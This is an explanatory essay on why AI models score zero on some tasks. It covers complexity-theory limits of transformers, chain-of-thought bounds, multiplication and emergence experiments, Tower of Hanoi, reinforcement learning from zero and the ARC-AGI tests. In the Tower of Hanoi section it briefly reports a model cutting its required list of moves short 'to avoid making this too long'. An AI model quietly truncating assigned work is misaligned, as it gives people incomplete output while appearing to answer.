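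Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰, assuming a fixed number of layers and numbers whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. Each layer consists of operations such as adding n numbers, multiplying and dividing, all of which fixed-depth circuits can do. Stacking a fixed number of those circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so more precise arithmetic does not remove the limit.

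Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallel design that makes it practical to train transformers at massive scale. They expect any equally parallel architecture to have similar limits.

The theorem rules out a task only if the task lies outside TC⁰. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a task that probably does. An object has 60 possible orientations, which correspond to the 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron. Given a starting orientation and a list of n turns, the model must name the final orientation. One can follow the turns one at a time, or combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Pairing takes three rounds for eight turns and about log₂ n rounds for n turns, so the depth it requires grows slowly with the length of the list.

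NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of this slowly growing depth can solve using gates with two inputs. The rotation task is one of the hardest in the class, in the sense that fixed-depth circuits for it could be used to build fixed-depth circuits for every other problem in NC¹. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but this had not been proved when He and colleagues wrote in September 2026. Assuming a slightly stronger version of that conjecture, they show that for long enough lists a single pass does essentially no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

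The list length at which a model fails depends on the model. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer without intermediate steps, those with two layers could follow about the first 8 turns, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Using the pairing method, a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle longer lists than any realistic test would contain. The theorem applies as the input grows without limit, so it does not imply that a model will score zero on a test with lists of ten turns.

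Some of their results must have another cause. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, never scored above 3% without a chain of thought, even on lists of four turns, and it did equally badly on two similar tasks that lie within TC⁰. He and colleagues correctly say that the scores agree with their theory, but a model of that depth could process four turns in one pass. On one of the tasks within TC⁰, a fixed-depth circuit can reach 100%, but their small models trained without a chain of thought reached only 25% on lists of 128 turns, because training did not find the solution.

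### Composing functions

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on what a single transformer layer can do in function composition, such as finding the birthday of someone's father from a list of fathers and a list of birthdays. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

In a single layer, the position that writes the answer collects all its information at once, so it cannot first find the father's name and then use it to look up his birthday. The information it collects from the list of birthdays must be enough to answer correctly for every possible father. With n people and n possible birthdays, the list holds n log₂ n bits. The layer can carry about H(d + 1)p bits, where H is the number of attention heads (the components that collect information), d is the number of values each head passes on, and p is the number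 of bits per value. If the list holds more than the layer can carry, some answers must be wrong. For example, a layer with 10 heads, 100 values per head and 16 bits per value can carry 16,160 bits, which is too few for a list of more than about 1,530 people.

The argument comes from communication complexity, the study of how much information separate parties must exchange to solve a problem together. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) uses it to prove a similar limit for one layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer.

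Peng and colleagues' theorem is about a single layer, so it does not support their broader conclusion that language models cannot compose functions reliably. With a second layer, a model can find the father in one layer and the birthday in the next. Writing down the father's name before looking for the birthday has the same benefit. Longer compositions, such as the birthday of a great-great-grandfather, need more layers or more written steps.

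### What written steps add

Each token of a chain of thought requires another pass through all the layers, and the model can read what it wrote in earlier passes. A chain of T tokens therefore allows up to T passes in sequence. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work as showing that a chain whose length can grow as a power of the input length extends what transformers can compute from TC⁰ to PTIME. PTIME contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length. It includes the rotation task, which the model can solve by writing the current orientation after each turn.

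*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that very short chains, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, do not take a model beyond TC⁰. There are few enough possible chains that a fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one that follows the model's rules, and read off its answer. With two symbols and 2 log₂ n steps, for example, there are n² chains.

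In experiments by He and colleagues, small models that wrote down every intermediate orientation solved lists of up to 128 turns perfectly. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of orientations with filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance. Models trained to write only every second orientation, or fewer, also stayed at chance. He and colleagues prove that a fixed number of steps is not enough for such a task as the lists grow, whether the model writes the steps down or performs them internally by feeding its hidden state back to itself. Filler tokens do not help either, because they add positions but no sequence of dependent steps.

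More precise lower bounds exist for an idealised transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. Amiri and colleagues proved that computing parity, multiplying and finding a median each require a number of steps at least proportional to the input length. Deciding whether one point in a loop-free network of one-way links can reach another requires a number of steps at least proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few such bounds are known.

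These bounds seem to conflict with the TC⁰ result, because parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰, but they assume a different idealised transformer. A transformer that can average over all positions can count, while one whose heads each attend to a single position cannot do so in one pass. Real models are more like the averaging kind, yet Amiri and colleagues cite evidence that they still need written steps for parity and multiplication. Training is not guaranteed to find a solution that a theorem permits.

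A token limit can also create a barrier when a task requires a minimum chain-of-thought length. Suppose a task needs one written step per input element, each step takes 50 tokens, and the harness cuts the model off after 2,000 tokens. The model can then complete at most 40 steps, so it will score zero on every problem with more than 40 elements. Doubling the limit would let the same model complete 80 steps.

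### What these theorems leave open

None of these results limits a model that can run code. A model that fails to follow 10,000 turns without running code could write a short loop that applies them one by one. For someone forecasting whether "AI" will do a task, the relevant system includes any tools the model's developers will allow.

The dependence on long inputs is hard to avoid because, for any single input length, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table. Theorems of this kind therefore usually describe how the required resources grow with input length. Peng and colleagues' bound is an exception because it gives a specific size at which a specific layer must fail.

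Another weakness is that the proof depends on a conjecture. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which many proofs of computational difficulty rested. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, points out that the conclusions of those proofs may still be true but have lost their support. The rotation barrier would lose its support in the same way if TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal.

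Assuming a weaker transformer avoids the need for the conjecture. If each number has a fixed number of bits however long the input is, and the model rounds after every operation, then one pass stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gate. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity. He and colleagues use this to show, without relying on a conjecture, that such a transformer's accuracy on the parity of random inputs falls to 50% as the inputs grow. This result applies to a real model only if its arithmetic meets these assumptions.

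### Tasks that no system can do

Some proofs apply to every computer program. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can answer certain questions. The best known, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. One could then write a program D that takes a program as input, uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. If D is given its own text, it stops exactly when H's answer is that it will not, so H is wrong about D.

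The undecidability of the halting problem limits every AI system, whatever its architecture, computing power or software tools. But it rules out only a method that gives the right answer for *all* programs. A system can still be right about many programs, and a table of correct answers would cover any finite list. A benchmark of halting questions needs an answer key, so somebody must already have found the answers. Undecidability therefore cannot explain why models score zero on it.

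Missing information can explain a zero on a finite test. If 1,000 answers are equally consistent with the information a system has, it will be right on average once in 1,000 attempts, however well it reasons. The faulty coding task that required the unmentioned name `get_annotation` comes close to this, because a model could only guess it. This barrier disappears once the model has the information, whether from a better task description, an internet search or training data that includes the original code.

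### The matrix multiplication exponent

Researchers in matrix multiplication failed for decades to reach a goal that a proof has now shown to be impossible. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that any algorithm can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. It cannot be below 2, because the result has n² entries to compute.

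Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and many of them still expected the true value to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that the method behind decades of improvements had reached its limit with a new record, and that opinions about whether the exponent is 2 rested on a sense of how the world should be. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it is. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, explains that he doubted them only because he saw no strong argument on either side.

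In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and other researchers soon re-proved it. Maier reports that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam also showed that this kind of argument could not go below 9/4. The barrier applied only to this kind of argument, so a different one might still have reached 2.

On November 24, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. The proof is by contradiction. A faster algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly compress a type of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would shrink these networks below the minimum size that a separate theorem establishes.

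The result also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices of any size takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that is about 2.8 million, compared with about 2.5 million under Markus Bläser's earlier bound of roughly 2.5n². The gap widens with n, and at n = 1,000,000 the new minimum is about six times the old one. Bläser's bound could not rule out an exponent of 2, because a constant factor does not affect the exponent.

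Decades of methods stalled near 2.37 because of their own limits, and a new method ended the plateau. Maier suggests that the true value explains the stall. It explains why none of the earlier methods reached 2, but not why they stopped near 2.37, since 2.25 was achievable all along.

In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch similarly asks whether AI failing to solve a problem for ten years would show that known techniques are not enough. He answers that it probably would not, because AI might not have made every connection between areas of mathematics, and companies might have stopped trying. In matrix multiplication, many experts still expected someone to reach exponent 2 after more than fifty years of failure.

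## Experiments that trace a zero score to its cause

For most tasks on which models score zero, no theorem shows that they must fail. To find the cause, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the model's size, its training, the prompt or the marking rule, and check whether the score stays at zero. Multi-digit multiplication suits these experiments because researchers can generate millions of problems, mark every digit and train small models from scratch.

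### Multi-digit multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, and that its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained to write out its working.

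Dziri and colleagues also looked for *grokking*, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They spent $50,000 on 420,000 training steps with answers alone and $40,000 on 30,000 steps with written working. Neither run improved results on larger problems.

Dziri and colleagues proposed two causes. The first was that the models matched fragments of problems they had seen instead of learning the procedure. When a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. The second was that errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and the model never recovers, it gets n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate per step, that probability is 82% for 20 steps and 0.7% for 500. The researchers suspected a fundamental weakness in models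 that produce text one token at a time, but they noted that transformers can in principle express multiplication and that their own budget did not allow longer training.

A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got a much smaller model, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. They used 808,000 training problems of each size. At first the training examples included the full working. The researchers then removed the working from the start, eight more tokens with each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained.

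| Model and method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, working gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, prompted to answer directly | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, prompted to write its working | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

The first two rows show the same model, which writes only the answer in both cases, so the training method caused the zeros in the first row. This does not refute Dziri and colleagues' result about larger problems, because Deng and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem sizes.

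Success depended on the details of the training. On seven-digit numbers, the model did worse when the researchers deleted 16 tokens at a time or started deleting from the end of the working. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained an extra model to predict the internal states of a "teacher" that had learned to write its working. With that method, GPT-2 Small reached 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones. Anyone who had tried only that method might have concluded that the model could not handle five digits. The newer method also had a limit, since accuracy on eleven-digit numbers was zero once all the working was gone, but above 70% when the model still wrote part of it.

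Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, investigated what goes wrong in ordinary training. They trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication. The model got fewer than 1% of products exactly right but about 81% of individual digits. The digit score had not changed after 60 passes through the data. A 12-layer model did no better, getting 80% of digits right.

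The model got 81% of digits right, but almost every product had a mistake in the middle. If errors had fallen independently on the eight digits of a product, about 19% of products would have been correct. A middle digit is harder to compute because it depends on several pairs of digits and on everything carried from the right, while the last digit depends on only one pair. The model learned the last two digits and the first one quickly, then the third from last. It never learned the other four, although they were the only remaining source of error. Training had settled in a *local optimum*, a state that small adjustments do not improve.

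The same small transformer reached 100% when the researchers gradually removed the intermediate steps. They found that the successful model's first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, where the second layer collected them. They could also read the running sum for each digit much more accurately from this model's internal states than from the failed model's.

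This suggested a remedy, so Bai and colleagues returned to training without intermediate working but added a second objective, predicting the running sum at each digit. The two-layer model then scored 99%. This is unusually good evidence about the cause of a zero score, because the failure disappeared when the researchers supplied what they had identified as missing. But they knew which intermediate quantity to supply, and nobody knows this for most tasks.

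Bai and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not help, but their results support this only for their own training setup. Deng and colleagues list another team's arithmetic-trained models, which answered four-digit problems directly with 80% accuracy at 100 million parameters and 95% at 2 billion. Those models differ in training as well as size, so they do not isolate the effect of size, but they show that models can learn to answer directly without training on working that is gradually removed.

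*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers as a line of digits. When the partial products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a model with 321 parameters is enough to do the multiplication. The paper criticizes researchers for asking what was wrong with transformers before asking what multiplication requires.

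### Flat curves and the choice of prompt

In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of BIG-Bench's more than 200 language tasks to form BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they excluded every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, so low scores were partly a result of the selection. "Hard" meant that the model scored below the human average, which could still be well above zero.

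On some of these tasks, larger models did little better than smaller ones when asked for an immediate answer. Suzgun and colleagues found that scores on such tasks increased with model size when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so the larger models already had an ability that they had not shown when answering immediately.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is difficult and has multiple steps, the model is large, and increasing model size alone improves scores relatively little. The biggest gain was for PaLM 540B, Google's largest model at the time, on grade-school mathematics problems. Smaller models gained less. Getting the full benefit required both a large model and the new prompt, so an experimenter who varied only one of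 them could have wrongly concluded that it did not matter.

Reasoning models need no such prompt, so a flat curve from 2022 has little bearing on what they can do.

### All-or-nothing marking

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models.

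Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the marking rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others. Under an exact-match rule, the model gets credit only if all five are right, which has probability p⁵. If p rises in equal steps through 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the expected exact-match score is 0.03%, 1%, 8% and 33%. On a test with 100 problems, the first model would almost certainly score zero. Real models' errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curve has roughly the shape that others had reported.

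"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers had to match exactly, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. The researchers then generated many more test problems and scored them by exact match. Every model performed above chance, which showed that the smaller test had missed some successes.

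Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two marking rules, exact match and multiple choice. This fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments because tasks marked by these rules may also differ from the other tasks in other ways.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, increased the number of attempts instead of the number of problems. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until one or two pass or it reaches a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. The number of passes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate.

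Hu and colleagues trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. On some tasks, the small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with size. An ordinary test would have recorded zero for the small models because of a floor effect, meaning it could not detect success rates that low. Hu and colleagues also used the smaller models' results to predict the largest model's coding score to within 0.05%.

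At such low rates, a lucky guess can look like ability, so in a task where the model names a film from a row of emojis, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It". The method does not suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small improvements. It also becomes very expensive when each attempt takes an AI agent hours.

Some jumps remain under finer measurement. On some of Hu and colleagues' tasks, progress was smooth but accelerated faster than the standard formula allows. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two large multiple-choice exams by the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise only after the models' overall error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

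Chance in training can also produce a zero. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error, so a model that scores zero may not do so if it is retrained from a different starting point. Some tasks may also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers.

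The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. When successive models score zero, partial credit is informative if it changes from model to model. In Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic tests, partial credit rose with model size, and models then began to give exact answers. In Bai and colleagues' multiplication tests, partial credit was high but stayed near 80%, and models did not give exact answers until the training changed.

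### Tower of Hanoi and the "collapse" of reasoning

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, used this and three other puzzles to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning. The researchers took 25 samples at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

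The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* places the sharp decline on Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, or 255 moves. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, then shorter ones near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. The Apple researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. They also reported that including an explicit algorithm in the prompt didn't help the models.

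Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Apart from the unsolvable river crossings, the main objection was that the models had to list every move. In a replication, a model had cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

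The token limit cannot explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, nine disks need about 5,000 tokens, and the limit of 64,000 would not be reached until 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have left. Lawsen's programming test also changes the task, because a model can write down the well-known algorithm without being able to carry out 32,767 moves itself. The test therefore does not contradict the Apple result, which is about carrying out a long procedure.

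Accumulating errors offer a simpler explanation for much of the Hanoi result. Suppose that a model gets each move wrong with probability 1%, whatever the number of disks, and never recovers. It would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, nine disks 0.6% and ten disks 0.003%. In 25 attempts at nine disks, it would succeed 0.15 times on average, so it would probably score zero even though it is as accurate on each move as it was with fewer disks.

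On this account, the Hanoi zeros are a floor effect, and better models would collapse at a higher number of disks. A model with a tenth of the error rate could manage a solution ten times as long, but that adds only about three disks. A model would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves to solve 20 disks in one pass half the time. Models could therefore improve steadily for many generations and still score zero on a test fixed at 20 disks.

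The account does not explain why chains of thought became shorter, or why models failed river crossings that take only 11 moves. Lawsen points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, whereas river crossing requires a search for a safe move.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a different harness to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call for every move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. It therefore never had to read a long history that might contain mistakes.

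The harness sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the first answer to lead by k votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of three reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion. The chance of completing all million moves without an error is then about 99.9%, compared with about 35% for a lead of two.

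Voting works only if the model does not repeat the same mistake. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times. The harness also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were wrong more often and their errors tended to coincide. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the completed solution contained no errors.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move was stable across puzzle sizes. This supports the view that models failed large puzzles because they required more moves, not because each move became harder. But the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Their method overcame a barrier to carrying out a known procedure, but the result doesn't show whether a model could find the procedure for an unfamiliar problem. *LEAD* (2026) used a format that separates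 errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the position, which a single score for the whole puzzle doesn't distinguish.

### Reinforcement learning from zero

In the kind of reinforcement learning used to train many reasoning models, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training therefore teaches a model nothing on the problems that most require new ways of reasoning.

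In training, a success rate of exactly zero differs greatly from a very low one. Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of success. A model that starts at one in a million reaches about one in 1,000 after ten rounds, and would still usually score zero in 100 attempts. Ten more rounds take it to about 50%. A model that starts at exactly zero stays there. Real training is less regular, but this is the floor-effect pattern of a long flat period followed by a sudden rise. The flat period alone does not show whether the true success rate is zero or just very low, and the grokking runs on multiplication show that a rise may never come.

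*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models' pass@N before and after reinforcement learning to test whether the training creates new abilities. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many attempts. The original models could already produce the trained models' successful lines of reasoning. Training made these more frequent and some other correct solutions rarer.

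In the Apple puzzles, however, models with extended reasoning beat their counterparts without it on medium-sized puzzles, even when both had the same total number of tokens. The strongest counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer on a more varied set of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved problems that the original model had failed in every attempt, including graph-colouring problems larger than those in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that training on suitably ordered problems can also extend what a model can solve.

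In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) questions whether zeros like those in the ProRL result are real. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to infer a short text-editing program from two examples of its effect. Strozzi grouped the test tasks by the structure of the program. In some groups of only three to five tasks, the model solved none with eight attempts at each. When Strozzi tested the model on many more tasks from the same groups, it solved between 5% and 38%.

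Such zeros can easily arise by chance. If a model can solve 20% of the tasks in a group, it will fail all four tasks in a random sample 41% of the time. A test with dozens of small groups will therefore contain several zeros by chance, and some will disappear on the next test even if the model has not changed. ProRL's zeros may have had a different cause, since Strozzi studied only one small model in one domain. Still, showing that a model started from zero requires enough tasks and attempts to rule out a low success rate.

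Strozzi then trained the model for two rounds on its own correct answers. With eight attempts per task, the model solved 46% of the easier tasks before this training and 53% after it. With 64 attempts, it solved 68% before and 61.5% after. The harder tasks and all four repetitions of the training showed the same reversal. As in the 2025 study, training had concentrated the model's attempts on solutions it could already find.

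Strozzi also argues that selection and self-training cannot reach the tasks that remained unsolved after 64 attempts, but the data do not establish this. A task with a success rate of one in 1,000 would remain unsolved after 64 attempts 94% of the time, so some of those tasks may be like the small groups that first scored zero.

### Telling a method-bound barrier from a floor effect

A better method can speed up progress that was already under way, so a higher score after a change of method does not by itself prove that a method-bound barrier existed. The experiments are more informative when combined.

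| What the experimenter changes | Expected with a floor effect | Expected with a method-bound barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Many more attempts or problems | Rare successes appear, and stronger models have more of them | No more successes than guessing would produce |
| Partial credit for incomplete answers | Rises from one generation to the next | Stalls short of full success |
| A larger model, same method | Success rate or partial credit improves | Little or no change |
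| A new method, same model size | The score may rise | The score can jump from near zero to high |

Four-digit multiplication fits the last column because a larger model and longer training left the digit score near 80%, while a new training objective brought the same small model to 99%. The GPT-3 arithmetic results and the PassUntil experiments fit the floor-effect column. Tower of Hanoi partly fits both. Lower error rates would gradually extend what a model can do in one pass, but the voting harness immediately allowed a small model to solve 20 disks.

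Partial credit has to measure something that leads to success. A model can get the first and last digits of a product right by using shortcuts that don't help with the middle ones, so an early rise in its digit score could wrongly suggest that it will soon get a whole product right. Scoring each digit position separately revealed this problem.

Outsiders can run only some of these tests on a commercial model, because they can change the prompt, the harness, the scoring and the number of attempts, but usually not its training or size. If the score stays at zero whatever they change, the cause could still be either a floor effect, where the test is too coarse to detect a small ability, or a barrier tied to the training method.

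## The ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can observe whether zero scores persist as developers change their methods. The ARC-AGI tests provide an unusually full record of this. Language models started near zero on all three versions and had reached high scores on each by December 2026.

### What a task looks like

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a system can do well on most tests if its training covered enough similar material, so a high score is weak evidence that it can learn something new. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and gave each puzzle its own rule so that memorised answers would not solve it.

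*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reproduces a task in which the input grid has short red lines. The output grid also has cyan diamonds, with each red line as an axis of symmetry. Grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and the rules draw only on ideas people acquire early in life, such as objects, symmetry and counting.

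A solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right to earn any credit. According to the same survey, the average worker on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk solved 77% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the average time as about 30 seconds per task.

ARC-AGI scores from different sets of tasks are not directly comparable, because the sets can differ in difficulty and in how much of them has leaked. Anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a *semi-private* set, which it sends to the companies' servers but does not publish. It tests competition entries on a *private* set, using machines with no internet access.

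### ARC-AGI-1: the zeros of one method

The GPT models took four years to climb from 0% to 5%, and GPT-4, partway through that period, still scored near 0%. A different kind of program did much better over the same years. In 2020, 913 teams entered the first ARC competition, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force *program search*. The winning program tried combinations of simple hand-written grid operations until one turned every example input into the right output, then applied that combination to the new grid.

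Brute-force program search dominated for three years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that brute force can solve at least 50% of ARC-AGI-1, though solving the whole test this way would take over 100 million candidate programs per task.

Neural networks caught up in the 2024 competition. The best open-source entry scored 53.5% on the private set using *test-time training*, in which the system keeps training during the test on the example pairs from the puzzles it has to solve.

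When GPT-4o answered directly, it solved 5% of the semi-private tasks and 9% of the public ones. ARC Prize reports that Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having it write 2,048 programs for each task and running them on the example pairs to see which ones worked. The method works because the example pairs make it easy to recognise a good program among thousands of bad ones. Much of GPT-4o's failure therefore came from how evaluators were using it. Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of programs, with no sudden threshold.

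Reasoning models came next. The table gives each score on the semi-private set, along with its log-odds. Under the item response formula, steady progress would appear as equal steps in log-odds.

| Model | Kind | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Base | 5% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Base | 14% | −1.8 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 18% | −1.5 |
| o3 as released, medium effort | Reasoning | 53% | 0.1 |
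| o3-preview, 6 samples per task | Reasoning | 75.7% | 1.1 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per task | Reasoning | 87.5% | 1.9 |

With six samples, o3-preview cost about $26 per task. With 1,024 samples, it cost about $4,560 per task, and its failure rate roughly halved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. The model still failed some puzzles that people find straightforward, including about 9% of the public evaluation tasks with 1,024 samples.

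OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 allows a partial comparison, because OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC tasks. Its training data probably still included some of them from the web. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports scores for this model of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort.

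The released o3 was a different model from the one that scored 75.7%. It had less computing power per answer, and OpenAI had tuned it for use in products. The difference between 53% and 75.7% therefore does not measure the effect of training on ARC. But even 41% is far above GPT-4o's 5%, so direct training on the puzzles cannot explain most of the rise.

### Was the architecture the barrier?

ARC Prize held that extra computing power could not have rescued GPT-4, writing that "architecture is everything". The best evidence for this view came later, in *ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the newest base language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than a year after reasoning models had succeeded. If base models had been improving steadily from a low start, they should have done much better by then. However, ARC Prize gives no figures for them, and the evidence is weaker if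 developers were by then putting most of their effort into reasoning models.

The 2024 scores do not clearly separate base models from reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a base model, came within four points of o1-preview in about a tenth of the time. At that point ARC Prize did not regard reasoning models as a break with the past. It said o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning but was still fitting a curve to its training data. Three months later it treated o3-preview as a qualitative change, although OpenAI had not disclosed how the model worked. ARC Prize guessed that o3-preview searched through many possible chains of thought and that a second model judged them.

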